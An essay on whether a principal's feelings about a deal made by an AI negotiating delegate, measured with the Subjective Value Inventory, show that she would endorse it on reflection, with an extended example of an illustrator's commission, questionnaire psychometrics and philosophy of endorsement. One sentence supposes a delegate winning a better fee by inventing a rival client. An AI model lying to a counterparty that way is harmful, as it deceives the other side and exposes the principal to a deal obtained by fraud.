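# Subjective value in negotiation as evidence that a principal endorses an AI delegate's deal

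## Deals struck by an AI delegate and the problem of judging them

In negotiation research, subjective value means the social, perceptual and emotional consequences of a negotiation for the person concerned, that is, how they feel about the deal, the process, the other side and themselves. Researchers developed the concept for people who bargain for themselves. Software now does some of this bargaining for them, which raises a new question. Do a person's feelings about a deal that a program made in their name show whether they would endorse it after thinking it over?

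A *delegate* is an AI system that negotiates for a person, the *principal*, and can commit them to terms. The *counterpart* is the other party to the deal, or that party's own delegate. Delegates are one kind of AI agent, which *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) defines as an autonomous software system that perceives, reasons and acts in digital environments to achieve goals for human principals. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares delegates with AI advisors and coaches, which leave the decision to the person. With a delegate, the principal may learn the terms only once they bind. Language models acted as delegates in *Project Deal* (2026), an office marketplace run by the AI developer Anthropic, where they bought and sold belongings for 69 employees and closed the deals without asking them to sign off.

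A deal's *objective value* is what its terms are worth to the principal, in money or in points from a payoff table. A party's *walk-away point*, which economists call a reservation price or reservation value, is the worst terms that party would accept. In a sale, it is the lowest price the seller would take or the highest the buyer would pay, and the two can agree on a price only if the buyer's limit is at least as high as the seller's. The difference between those limits is the surplus, which the two sides divide by haggling over the price.

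### Mara's commission

Mara is a freelance illustrator. A publisher wants to commission her, and she has her AI delegate negotiate, instructing it only to get "a fair fee, and keep them happy to hire me again". The delegate agrees to a fee of $2,400, delivery in five weeks and three rounds of revisions. The publisher would have paid $3,000 for the same work on the same schedule, but Mara does not know this and is unlikely to find out. When asked how she feels about the deal, she says she is pleased.

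Neither Mara nor anyone else can tell from the contract alone whether the delegate did well. It accepted $600 less than the publisher would have paid, which looks bad, but Mara also wanted the publisher to hire her again. Pushing for the full amount might have lost her the next commission, or the editor might not have minded. Her reaction is the one piece of evidence that is easy to get. What does her being pleased show about whether she would endorse the deal on reflection?

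### Why nobody can simply mark the deal

Mara's instruction is vague. "Fair" could mean the going rate for such work, a decent return on her hours, or an even split of the surplus, and these may well be three different sums. She wants the other party to be "happy to hire me again" but doesn't say how much she would give up for that, and it might be $50 or $500. She does not mention revisions.

Principals have good reason to be this brief. Shahidi and colleagues expect demand for AI agents to depend partly on how users weigh the quality of decisions against the effort they save, and a principal who must first write out every preference saves very little effort. Designers of automated negotiators faced this problem long before language models could negotiate. To spare users "elicitation fatigue", Baarslag and Gerding, in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, proposed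 an agent that questions its user during the negotiation and decides at every stage how much more to ask, given the effort each answer takes. Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *When will negotiation agents be able to represent us?*, named accurate representation as one of three themes that would advance the field, along with a long-term perspective and user trust. Language models have made instructions easier to give, but not necessarily more complete. One participant in the Anthropic marketplace wanted "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler", a wish about as imprecise as Mara's.

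Even a patient interviewer might not get a full set of preferences from Mara, because she may not have one. For example, she may never have asked herself what a round of revisions is worth.

Researchers who test negotiating agents avoid these problems by writing the users' preferences themselves. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, used seven bargaining games in which each user has a utility function, a rule that turns any possible agreement into a payout, so a deal can be graded by calculating its payout. In one game, two campers divide food, water and firewood, and each item has a fixed value per unit for each camper. In another, closer to Mara's case, an engineer and a manager settle an hourly rate and the length of a contract. The users are simulated, and a language model plays any user who takes part in the negotiation.

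Mara has no such rule. Suppose the publisher had also been willing to sign for $2,200 with one round of revisions instead of three. If each round costs Mara $150 of her time, that contract would have left her with $2,050, compared with $1,950 from the one she got, and the delegate chose badly. If each round costs her $50, the other contract would have left her with $2,150, compared with $2,250 from the one she got, and the delegate chose well. The break-even is $100 a round, and nobody has worked out whether a round costs her more or less than that. *What do people value when they negotiate?* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu), which introduced the standard questionnaire for subjective value, notes that in many cases negotiators would find it challenging even to quantify their own outcomes and add them up across several issues.

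One remedy is to ask the principal for the missing values. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a later experiment in which employees' agents traded books, participants ranked ten books so that the company could compare each agent's ranking with the participant's own. A reader can rank ten books in a few minutes, but an illustrator and a publisher would have thousands of possible contracts to consider if fee, deadline and revisions could all vary, even without accounting for the value of goodwill.

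Suppose, though, that only the fee mattered. A grader would still need two figures that the contract does not contain. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), which deals with training small language models to bargain, gives the reward used in a simulated marketplace: a buyer's delegate scores 1 for a deal at the seller's walk-away price, 0 for a deal at the buyer's own, and a fraction for anything in between. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, a benchmark of consumer and peer-to-peer negotiations, measures the share of the surplus in a similar way:

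(v − r) / (v* − r)

Here v is the value of the agreement to the principal, r is the principal's walk-away value, and v* is the best value that an agent faithful to the principal could have reached. For Mara, counting the fee alone, v is $2,400 and v* is $3,000. She never stated an r, and the score for the same contract depends on it. If she would have walked away below $1,800, the delegate captured half of the surplus, which is what she asked for on one reading of "fair". If she had other work lined up and would have refused anything under $2,200, the score falls to 0.25. If she was short of money and would have taken $1,200, it rises to 0.67.

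The $3,000 is even harder to learn, because the publisher has good reason to keep it private. Liu built a scripted counterparty that offers exactly the principal's limit once it learns it, and then refuses to move. The script is deliberately harsher than today's language models, but it does what negotiators fear the other side will do if they disclose their limit. When the parties expect to deal again, they have reason to keep their limits private even after the deal is done. If an editor told Mara about the $3,000, she would bring it up at the next commission. Curhan and colleagues note that outside a classroom exercise, people may know the exact dollar value of their deal but rarely know the value of the best deal the other side would have accepted. They consider it implausible, "not to mention uncomfortable", that both parties would fully debrief after a real negotiation and reveal their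 targets and breaking points.

Negotiators learn little about the other side, and delegation takes away some of that, since someone who bargains in person at least hears how quickly the other side gives way. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, a user who is present sees the private exchange with their own agent but never the talks between the two agents, and must consent to the final deal on that basis. A real service could show Mara the whole transcript, but what the publisher said in a negotiation is not a reliable guide to what it would have paid. A sign-off step has the same weakness, because she could veto the deal but still wouldn't know the most the publisher would have paid, which she would need to know to use the veto well.

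Theory can sometimes provide the missing standard. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining over supply contracts, compares the agents' results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. This is a set of strategies in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs about the other, and revises those beliefs consistently as offers come in. The equilibrium gives reference values for when the parties should agree, what form of contract they should choose and how they should divide the surplus. These values were available only because economists had already solved a model of that bargaining problem. Nobody has solved one for Mara and her publisher, and doing so would take far more effort than a $2,400 job justifies.

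Liu takes a different approach and judges the delegate's conduct as well as its deal. Human agents owe legal duties to their principals, and Liu's benchmark turns five of these into checks on the record of a negotiation. The agent must not bind the principal to terms worse than their limit. It must also stay within its authority, keep the principal's secrets, make no false factual claims for them, and pursue the available remedies when the other side stonewalls. This is better than counting closed deals, but it presupposes a mandate with numbers in it: a threshold above which the agent may accept alone, and a floor below which it may never go. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) presupposes the same kind of mandate. Its principal supplies facts, bounds and instructions that the other side never sees, and several of the ways to fail involve not protecting them. Mara's one line contains no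 floor, so a $2,400 deal cannot breach one. Her delegate could have behaved impeccably and still misjudged how much goodwill she wanted to buy.

### Good terms, satisfaction and endorsement

An AI delegate's deals are hard to judge partly because people may want different things from the delegate. They may want good terms, a satisfied principal, or a deal that the principal would endorse on reflection.

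Economists judge a deal by how good its terms are. The central question in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* is whether agents advance their principals' economic interests, and for a firm that buys components, this may be nearly all that matters. But Mara asked for something besides money. A defender of the economic standard can reply that goodwill is also worth money, because it can bring future commissions, and that a complete payoff table would include it. That is true in principle, but the table would then have to state what Mara values and how much, and somebody would have to learn that from her.

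The principal's satisfaction is how she feels about the deal. Researchers measure it with the Subjective Value Inventory, a 16-question survey that also covers her feelings about herself, the process and the relationship. Her feelings deserve some weight whatever else they indicate, because a service that leaves people miserable about good contracts is a poor service.

A principal reflectively endorses a deal if, once she understands it and has considered it in light of her own values, she judges that it was right to make it in her name. The reason to hold a delegate to this standard is what the principal hands over, which Liu summarises as authority to bind her, private information and a stake in the outcome. Mara has to live with the contract and with the way her delegate obtained it, and a good price by market standards does not settle whether she would have wanted it done.

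The standards can disagree in almost any combination. Mara might learn of the $3,000 and decide, after thinking it over, that it was worth giving up $600 for an editor who likes working with her. She would then endorse a deal on terms well short of the best. If the delegate had instead got $2,950 by inventing a rival client, the terms would be excellent and Mara would be delighted until she found out about the lie. She might also be disappointed with a fee of $2,400 because she had hoped for $3,500, yet agree on reflection that the delegate was right to take it.

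Of the three, endorsement has the best claim to be what a principal is owed, but it is by far the hardest to observe. Someone would have to show Mara the terms, the transcript and, if they could get it, the publisher's limit, then give her time to think before asking whether she endorses the deal. Her considered verdict would be the best available sign of reflective endorsement, though an imperfect one. For a single commission, this process could take longer than the negotiation Mara wanted to avoid. A company whose delegates close thousands of small deals could not do it routinely.

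A survey takes a few minutes and needs nothing from the publisher. A developer can average its scores across deals over illustration fees, bicycles and rent deposits, and compare the averages between versions of a delegate. The survey also includes questions about the relationship with the other side, which is half of what Mara asked for and which a price does not measure. A developer may therefore be tempted to use the survey as a proxy for endorsement, meaning a substitute for a measure that is harder or impossible to take.

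Mara's being pleased counts in favour of endorsement only if principals who would endorse their deals are pleased more often than principals who would not. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of those who would endorse their deals are pleased, and 30 per cent of those who would not. An observer who began at even odds about Mara should then move to 75 per cent on hearing that she is pleased. If the 30 per cent were really 80, the observer should move only to 53 per cent, and the survey would be very weak evidence. Mara's own case gives some reason to worry that the higher figure is closer to the truth. Had the publisher's limit been $2,400 and not $3,000, she could have received the same contract with the same covering message, and she would have been just as pleased. Her feelings cannot respond to a fact she has not learned, although her verdict on reflection might well depend on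 it.

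## Subjective value and the questionnaire that measures it

Mara said only that she was pleased. A negotiation researcher would want to know whether she was pleased with the $2,400, the editor's courtesy, or not having to haggle. Curhan and colleagues introduced "subjective value" as an umbrella term for all such reactions. Their 2006 definition, quoted in *The Effects of Subjective Value on Future Consequences*, includes the word "perceptual", which was not in the definition in their 2005 working paper. The addition is useful because some of what they measure is closer to belief than to feeling. For example, someone who thinks the other side listened to her has a belief about what happened, and it may be wrong.

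Curhan and colleagues started from a 1990 review by Thompson, which divided the results of negotiations into economic ones, such as who got how much, and social psychological ones. The social psychological results were negotiators' perceptions of the bargaining situation, the other party and themselves. Curhan and colleagues put feelings about the final terms in a separate category because these lie between the economic and the social psychological results.

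Mood is less specific than subjective value, which concerns one particular negotiation. If Mara has slept well, she may feel good about most things that day, including a poor contract. A questionnaire can't separate the two completely, because a cheerful respondent may mark every answer a little higher.

A single question about satisfaction is narrower, since most people will take it to be about the terms. Mara could be satisfied with her fee and still distrust the editor who agreed to it, and a single rating would not show her distrust.

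Subjective value also differs from actual fairness. It includes whether the process felt fair to the negotiator, and an unfair process can feel fair. Curhan and colleagues point out that a negotiator may be pleased with an outcome that she admits is unfair in her favour. Mara might also feel cheated by an editor who treated her fairly, because a friend once got more.

### Why researchers care how negotiators feel

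For a long time researchers treated such feelings as secondary. Curhan and colleagues cite a count in which only 16 per cent of negotiation studies from 1993 to 2002 measured perceptions or attitudes. Research teams also used different measures, so their findings were hard to compare. The working paper gives three reasons to take subjective value more seriously.

One reason subjective value matters is that it is a good in itself. People often give up money to protect a relationship or to avoid feeling that they have treated someone badly, and in laboratory bargaining games they do so even with anonymous strangers. The paper's literary example is the O. Henry story in which a husband and wife each sell their most prized possession to buy the other a present, and each sale makes the other's present useless. Few readers think the couple gained nothing, even though both made a mistake in economic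 terms. If the editor treats Mara with respect, that is worth something to her even if she never works for the publisher again.

Subjective value also serves as the negotiator's intuition about how well she did. Mara doesn't know the publisher's limit, and most negotiators similarly don't know the other party's, so they rely on this intuition and act on it. A negotiator who wrongly believes she did badly may avoid the other party next time, and her feelings will predict this better than her actual result would. Feelings might therefore forecast behaviour even when they are inaccurate, but this is no reason to trust them as a measure of the deal.

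The last reason is that good feelings may lead to better deals later. A negotiator who leaves the other side content may gain a reputation that helps her. Rapport may encourage both sides to share information next time, and goodwill helps them carry out the contract and settle disputes they did not foresee. This was largely conjecture in 2005. In *The objective value of subjective value*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010) found that negotiators who felt better after one round earned more in the next.

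### From 103 lists to sixteen questions

Curhan and colleagues asked 103 people what they value in a negotiation. They were 43 undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 32 people who answered notices in Boston stations, squares and shops, and 28 union and management negotiators attending a workshop. Each recalled two negotiations from the past year, one personal and one in business, listed everything that had mattered to them, and rated the importance of each item from 1 to 7. The researchers defined negotiation as any situation in which people have to communicate with someone else to reach a goal, which included one participant's attempt to get a father to listen.

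Participants listed between four and five items for each negotiation, and four coders sorted the items into 20 categories, ranging from price and quality to saving face, being heard, and moral or religious concerns. The terms of the deal came up most often, making up about 47 per cent of all items. Yet by the researchers' count, half of the participants mentioned no such terms. Those who listed both terms and other concerns rated them almost equally, giving terms 5.38 and other concerns 5.31 in business negotiations, and 5.37 and 5.38 in personal ones.

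The authors conclude that researchers may "dramatically underrate" subjective outcomes, but their evidence supports only the weaker claim that negotiators care about more than the terms of the deal. They asked people to write down what was important to them, so it is not surprising that people rated most of those items highly. Some of the more striking averages also rest on very few answers. Morality scored 6.7 out of 7 in business negotiations, but it accounted for only 1.1 per cent of the roughly 900 items, or about ten.

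Twenty categories are too many for a practical survey, so Curhan and colleagues looked for broader groups. They wrote two examples from each category on index cards and asked 15 members of the Program on Negotiation, a research consortium based at Harvard, to sort the 40 cards into piles that made sense to them. The researchers defined the distance between two cards as the number of people who had put them in different piles, from 0 to 15. They then used cluster analysis to group cards that were close together, and multidimensional scaling to plot the cards as points on a map.

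Both techniques suggested the same four groups: feelings about the instrumental outcome (the terms), the self, the process and the relationship. Process and relationship were close enough to form a larger group, which the researchers named rapport. The experts had each made about seven piles, but the researchers settled on four groups because these were easy to interpret and changed little when they tried other numbers of groups. These criteria are sensible but leave room for judgement, and another team might have chosen three or five.

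The first two authors then drafted 66 questions, and 141 business students at Berkeley answered them about a recent negotiation. For each of the four parts, the researchers kept four questions that went together well without merely repeating one another. These 16 questions make up the Subjective Value Inventory (SVI), which Elfenbein, one of its three developers, describes as freely available for research and teaching.

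The researchers then tested whether the 16 questions fell into four parts, using new answers from 272 master's students in Los Angeles. Half the students had just finished a salary negotiation in class, and the other half described one from their own lives. The researchers compared three models of the answers. The one-factor model explains all 16 answers by a single general feeling about the negotiation. The three-factor model has separate feelings about the outcome, the self and rapport. The nested model keeps those three but splits rapport into process and relationship.

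Fifteen years later, Lorenzo Lago, Morales Domínguez and Sabucedo Cameselle (2020), in *Spanish Adaptation of the Subjective Value Inventory*, repeated the comparison with 345 Spanish students and professionals, each of whom described a real negotiation. They said they knew of no other study since the original that had checked the questionnaire's statistical properties. The table gives four common measures of how well each model reproduces the pattern in the answers, and the cut-offs the Spanish team applied. Lower is better for all except CFI, where higher is better, up to a maximum of 1.

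| Model | χ²/df | RMSEA | SRMR | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor, Los Angeles | 3.88 | .103 | .070 | .860 |
| Three factors, Los Angeles | 2.98 | .085 | .072 | .906 |
| Nested, Los Angeles | 2.75 | .080 | .054 | .920 |
| Nested, Spain | 1.86 | .050 | .068 | .98 |
| *Cut-off for a good fit* | *below 3* | *.06 or less* | *.08 or less* | *.95 or more* |

The nested model fitted best in both countries. In Los Angeles it clearly beat the other two but missed two of the four cut-offs for good fit. It fitted the Spanish data much better. Both studies rule out the one-factor model fairly firmly, since it should have done as well as the others if people's answers reflected only a general good or bad feeling.

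### Scoring Mara's answers

Suppose Mara had bargained with the publisher in person and filled in the SVI afterwards. She would answer each question from 1 to 7 or mark it as not applicable. On most questions, 1 means "not at all" and 7 means "a great deal" or "perfectly". Two others, on her competence and her impression of the other side, run from negative to positive, with 4 as neutral. Questions 3 and 5 are about bad experiences, so the scorer reverses them by subtracting each answer from 8.

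| Part | Subject of the question | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1. Satisfaction with how far the terms benefit her | 6 | 6 |
| | 2. Satisfaction with the balance between her result and the publisher's | 5 | 5 |
| | 3. A sense of having lost or given in (reversed) | 2 | 6 |
| | 4. Whether the terms fit outside standards, such as precedent or normal practice in the trade | 5 | 5 |
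| Self | 5. Loss of face or wounded pride (reversed) | 1 | 7 |
| | 6. Whether she acted on her principles and values | 6 | 6 |
| | 7. Whether she now feels more or less competent as a negotiator | 5 | 5 |
| | 8. Whether she behaved appropriately | 6 | 6 |
| Process | 9. Whether the publisher took account of what she wanted | 5 | 5 |
| | 10. Whether the publisher listened to her concerns | 5 | 5 |
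| | 11. Fairness of the process | 6 | 6 |
| | 12. Satisfaction with how easy it was to agree | 4 | 4 |
| Relationship | 13. Overall impression of the publisher | 6 | 6 |
| | 14. Whether the negotiation led her to trust the publisher | 5 | 5 |
| | 15. Satisfaction with the resulting relationship | 6 | 6 |
| | 16. Whether it laid a good foundation for working together again | 6 | 6 |

Mara's scores average 5.5 for outcome, 6.0 for self, 5.0 for process and 5.75 for relationship, and the average of all 16 scores is 5.56. She is content with the deal and thinks well of the publisher, but she found it fairly hard to reach an agreement. In this example Mara does the bargaining herself because several of the questions assume that she did.

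Anyone comparing scores across studies should check which version the respondents saw. *Subjective Value Inventory (SVI)*, a classroom handout by Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2005), uses answers from 1 to 5, so a 5 there is the best possible score. The 2006 article by Curhan and colleagues keeps the four parts, but its wording seems to differ slightly from the working paper's. In the list of questions that Lorenzo Lago and colleagues attribute to the article, one about the effect on the respondent's self-image replaces the one about behaving appropriately. Lago and colleagues also report a slightly worse fit for the original nested model, with an RMSEA of .083 and a CFI of .914. The American reliabilities and correlations below come from the working paper, and those for the published form may differ a little.

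### How consistent the answers are

A measure is reliable to the extent that it is free of random error. When a survey has several questions on the same subject, researchers usually estimate reliability from how well the answers agree. The standard index is Cronbach's alpha, which for standardised questions is

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

Here k is the number of questions and r̄ is the average correlation between pairs of them. Curhan and colleagues report alphas of .86 for the outcome part, .85 for process, .88 for relationship and .63 for self, which is below a common minimum of .70. With four questions, an alpha of .86 implies an average correlation of about .6 between any two, and .63 implies about .3.

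The Spanish figures were .76 for outcome, .75 for process, .86 for relationship and .57 for self, so the self part fell short in both countries. Its questions cover rather different things. A negotiator who bluffs well may feel competent but also feel that she betrayed her principles, which would raise one answer and lower the other. Curhan and colleagues suggest that feelings about the self may have several aspects. Lorenzo Lago and colleagues propose dropping that part from the questionnaire. This would improve the statistics but remove the only question about the respondent's principles and values.

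They also based the proposal on a comparison of men and women. With all 16 questions, the four-part structure fit poorly (RMSEA .12, CFI .88), so the same average score might mean different things for the two groups. Removing the self part improved the fit (RMSEA .09, CFI .94). They call this acceptable, although both figures still miss the cut-offs they had set for a good fit. Anyone who uses the SVI to compare how men and women feel about their deals should be cautious about small differences.

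The parts also overlap. In the American data, process and relationship correlated at .83, close to the maximum of roughly .86 that random error allows for measures with reliabilities of .85 and .88. Curhan and colleagues treated them as separate for theoretical reasons, since process has more to do with "cold" judgements about how the discussion went and relationship with "hot" reactions to a person. Outcome correlated at .70 with process and .72 with relationship, while self was more distinct, with correlations of .49 to .54. In Spain, process and relationship again correlated strongly, at .78, but outcome was much less tied to them, at .38 for process and .42 for relationship. How much people's view of the terms affects their view of the other side may therefore depend on who they are and what they were negotiating about.

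Reliability limits what a single questionnaire can show. If scores on each part vary between people with a standard deviation of one point, Mara's self score has a typical error of about 0.6 points and her outcome score has a typical error of about 0.4. The half-point gap between her scores of 6.0 and 5.5 could easily be noise. A developer can greatly reduce random error by averaging thousands of questionnaires, but averaging doesn't help if the questions measure the wrong thing.

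### What the scores measure

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture. Reliability does not guarantee it, since answers to four questions about a person's shoe size would agree almost perfectly but reveal nothing about a negotiation. Researchers cannot observe subjective value directly, so they examine how the questionnaire's scores correlate with other measures. The scores should correlate with established measures of closely related things (convergent validity) and be largely unrelated to measures of different things (divergent or discriminant validity). They should also predict the outcomes that the theory implies.

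Curhan and colleagues tested this with 104 master's students on a negotiation course at MIT. Randomly matched pairs negotiated the transfer of recycling equipment from an engineering firm to a manufacturer. Every possible term was worth a set number of points to each side. On some issues one side's gain was the other's loss, on some both sides wanted the same thing, and on some both could gain by trading concessions. Afterwards the students completed the SVI along with existing scales for trust, satisfaction and four kinds of justice.

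Most of the predictions held. Trust in the other party correlated most strongly with the process part (.64) and the relationship part (.57). Fair distribution of the gains correlated with outcome (.62), fair procedure with process (.67), and respectful treatment with relationship (.63). Adequate explanation was predicted to correlate mainly with process, but it correlated about equally with process (.65) and relationship (.66). All of these scales record negotiators' perceptions, so the results support the SVI as a measure of felt fairness but do not show whether the students actually treated each other fairly.

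A single question about satisfaction with the outcome correlated at .83 with the outcome part of the SVI and at .81 with the whole SVI, so a developer who wanted only an overall score would lose little by asking one question instead of 16. The main reason to use the longer form is to measure the separate parts, because the single question correlated at only .53 with the self part and .61 with the relationship part.

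Correlations like these tend to be high because the same people filled in all of the scales at one sitting. Some people also tend to give high ratings whatever the question. To check for this, the study compared the SVI with six personality traits, including agreeableness, neuroticism and Machiavellianism, and found no significant correlation. That makes it less likely that the scores reflect a cheerful temperament, but it does not rule out a passing good mood, which the study did not measure.

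The comparison with points matters most for judging deals by how people feel. The researchers standardised each student's points against those of others in the same role. Points correlated at only .25 with feelings about the outcome, and not significantly with feelings about the self (−.06), the process (.16) or the relationship (.05). A correlation of .25 means that points account for about 6 per cent of the variation in feelings about the outcome. If both measures are normally distributed, the student with more points in a random pair would also be happier with the outcome about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

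The students did not know how others in their role had done, which was the standard the researchers used, but this ignorance is probably not the whole explanation. Two of the four outcome questions concern the balance between the two sides and whether the terms fit outside standards. A student who took nearly all of the points might honestly give low marks on both. The .25 therefore probably understates how well the students could judge their own results. On the other hand, their exercise gave every term a fixed points value, which Mara's commission lacked.

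Curhan and colleagues treat the low figure of .25 as a finding about negotiators, who may draw the wrong lessons from experience because they misjudge how they did. The figure would count heavily against the SVI if the questionnaire were meant to measure how good a deal is, but they do not claim that it does. These studies support the SVI as a measure of how people feel after they have bargained for themselves. That does not show that it also measures whether a principal endorses a deal, so using it that way requires separate evidence.

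### Whether people value what they say they value

Curhan and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their research is that people may not value what they say they value. The research relied on self-report from the first lists to the final questionnaire. People may not know what motivated them in a negotiation, or they may prefer to mention fairness and not winning. The researchers tried to reduce the second problem by having participants write their lists privately instead of telling an interviewer, but this doesn't help when people are mistaken about their own motives.

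They give two replies. The first is that what people say they value is important in its own right, and that it makes little sense to check something inherently subjective against an objective standard. This is a reasonable defence of studying what people say, but it does not show that what they say is what they value. The second reply is empirical and stronger. Students' SVI scores predicted which classmates they asked to have as teammates weeks later, when part of their grade depended on it. So the answers reflected more than politeness, at least among students. The authors warn that students may not be typical, since in the first study they differed from the other groups in what they listed. Professional negotiators, for example, mentioned trust far more often.

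Even if every answer is sincere, the SVI does not record how much each thing matters to the respondent. The first study collected ratings of importance, but the questionnaire does not ask for them, and an overall average gives every question the same weight. Mara asked her delegate to keep the publisher happy, so a drop of two points in the relationship part might matter far more to her than a drop of two points in the process part, but either would lower her overall score by half a point.

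The 16-item questionnaire also has no question directly about the effect on people outside the negotiation. In the first study, participants in 22 per cent of the business negotiations listed such an effect among the things that had mattered to them. Suppose the five-week deadline forces Mara to let down a charity to which she had promised a poster. She could sincerely give the publisher high marks for courtesy, trust and fairness and still wish she had turned the commission down.

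## Reflective endorsement and how it differs from satisfaction

If Mara likes the editor and is happy with the fee, but wishes she had turned the commission down because of the charity, she is satisfied with the deal but does not endorse it. She would endorse it only if, after understanding the deal and reflecting on it, she judged that it was right to make it in her name.

Under this definition, Mara judges the delegate's act of committing her to the terms. She judges it by her own values, so an economist can't overrule her if she cares more about the charity than about $600. Her satisfaction is how she feels about the deal now, but she may never have made the judgement that endorsement requires, because it may depend on what she would conclude if she knew more and thought about it.

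Philosophers developed the idea of reflective endorsement to explain free will, moral obligation and what is good for a person, and did not have contracts in mind.

### Standing behind a decision

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compares two drug addicts who both crave the drug and take it. One hates his addiction and wants to be moved by his desire to abstain. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, a desire to be moved by a particular desire. By forming it, the unwilling addict sides with his desire to abstain and makes it "more truly his own", so he can sensibly claim that he takes the drug against his will. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which of them moves him.

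The contract is legally Mara's, much as the craving is the addict's, but she may not stand behind it. The parallel is loose, since the delegate's decision was never one of her desires and she has to adopt or disown it afterwards. Frankfurt's theory also requires very little reflection. He allows that people may form second-order volitions capriciously, without thinking seriously about what is at stake, so a principal who shrugs and accepts whatever the delegate did might count as standing behind the deal.

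Gary Watson objected in 1975 that if a desire needs a higher desire to approve it, the higher one seems to need approval too. Frankfurt had already answered that a decisive commitment ends the series, but Watson called this arbitrary. Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later conceded that his notion of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure". Mara could run into the same regress by endorsing the deal, then doubting the standards she used, then doubting her doubts. In practice she can stop when further thought no longer changes her answer, though this rule of thumb leaves Watson's problem unsolved.

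The phrase "reflective endorsement" comes from Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, a set of lectures on why moral claims bind us. She starts from the worry that morality might not survive reflection. She argues that if people think hard about where moral claims come from and still endorse them, the claims bind them. She reads Kant as applying a similar test to every impulse before a person may treat it as a reason for acting. One can apply this test to an illustrator's fee without accepting her theory of morality. Mara's pleasure at the news of the deal is a first reaction of the kind Korsgaard has in mind, and on this view it gains authority only if Mara steps back from it and still agrees with it.

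Other philosophers also considered what a person would want if they knew the relevant facts. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant information. Peter Railton, in "Moral Realism" (1986), asked what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids.

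Railton's version fits delegation well. If Mara knew the publisher's limit, she would ask for $3,000. But she might want a delegate that did not know the limit to settle for $2,400, because pushing could have lost the next commission. She can therefore regret the missing $600 and still think the delegate was right. However, Brandt and Railton were explaining rational desire and a person's good, and under the definition used here the judge is the actual principal, not an idealised one.

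### Sumner's condition

Wayne Sumner comes closest to saying when a person's report of satisfaction should be decisive. In *Welfare, happiness, and ethics*, Sumner (1996) connects his theory closely with life satisfaction and gives feelings a larger role than most theories of welfare do. But he does not take reports of satisfaction at face value, because he holds that happiness amounts to welfare only if it is authentic, which requires the person to be informed and autonomous. Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, quotes and criticises these two requirements.

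The case for requiring that endorsement be informed rests on the example of a businessman who dies believing that his family loves him, his town respects him and his firm is sound. But his wife has been unfaithful, his children wanted the car, the townspeople wanted his donations and his partner has been embezzling. He was satisfied with a life he did not have. *The Elements of Well-Being*, an article in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, notes that people can feel satisfied with their lives while deluded about almost everything except that feeling. For Sumner, when people see their circumstances clearly, nobody has grounds to question their verdict, and each is "sovereign over her well-being". When they have misread their circumstances, it is unclear whether they are endorsing their lives as they really are.

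Sumner requires people to know only about the parts of life that clearly matter to them, and they know enough when nothing further would change their assessment. He also leaves it to the businessman to judge his own life once he learns the truth. The man might decide that it was a farce, or that it was great anyway.

The autonomy requirement deals with people who know their circumstances well but have learned to expect too little. Sumner's examples are the hopeless beggar, the dominated housewife and the hardened unemployed. He objects that "they have never had the opportunity to form their own values at all", not that their values are wrong. Petersen takes the requirement to exclude satisfaction that results from things like coercion, indoctrination or exploitation.

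Under these requirements, a principal who says she is satisfied with a deal can be taken at her word if nothing she could learn about the parts that matter to her would change how she feels, and nobody has distorted the standards by which she judges it. If both conditions hold for Mara, her satisfaction is good evidence that she would endorse the deal. A questionnaire does not show whether either holds.

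Authentic satisfaction still differs from endorsement. Sumner wrote about whole lives, and a person can be authentically satisfied with her life while regretting many contracts. For him, being satisfied also involves affirming the conditions of one's life, which is something like a judgement. A principal who circles 6 out of 7 on a survey may be reporting a state that involves much less judgement.

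Petersen thinks Sumner's requirements fail even when applied to lives. In one of his cases, a man holds a gun to someone's head, counts to ten and walks away. The gun was a toy, so the victim's terror rested on a false belief, and Sumner's theory seems to imply that the victim's welfare did not fall during the count. That is hard to believe. This is a serious objection to a theory of welfare, but a much weaker one to the condition for deals. Mara's uninformed pleasure can be good for her, just as the terror was bad for the victim, and still be a poor guide to what she would think of the contract if she understood it.

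Petersen's remark about people who would rather not know is more awkward here. He suspects that fewer of us would deny that the businessman's life went well if the businessman had preferred to keep his pleasant illusions. Mara might likewise ask her delegate never to tell her what the other side would have paid, so that she can enjoy her work rather than brood over lost money. She has then endorsed a policy of not looking, which deserves respect, but she might not endorse each deal made under it.

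### Four states that one rating can hide

*Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025), a paper from the Happier Lives Institute, divides mental states into at least three kinds: affective (involving pleasure), conative (involving desire) and cognitive (involving reasoning). This distinction helps separate four things a principal might mean by "I'm happy with it".

Being pleased with a deal is a feeling, whereas judging it good is a cognitive assessment that needs a benchmark, such as the going rate or what a friend got. Someone can judge a stranger's contract good and feel nothing. A principal can also put up with a deal without being pleased with it or approving of it, if she accepts that the contract binds her and decides that fighting it isn't worth the trouble. To endorse the deal, she must judge that committing her to it was right by her own standards and be willing to accept the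 decision as her own.

Putting up with a deal is easy to mistake for endorsing it, because the principal carries out the contract without protest either way. But if she could cancel at no cost and with no hard feelings, she would cancel a deal she was only putting up with and would ordinarily keep one she endorsed.

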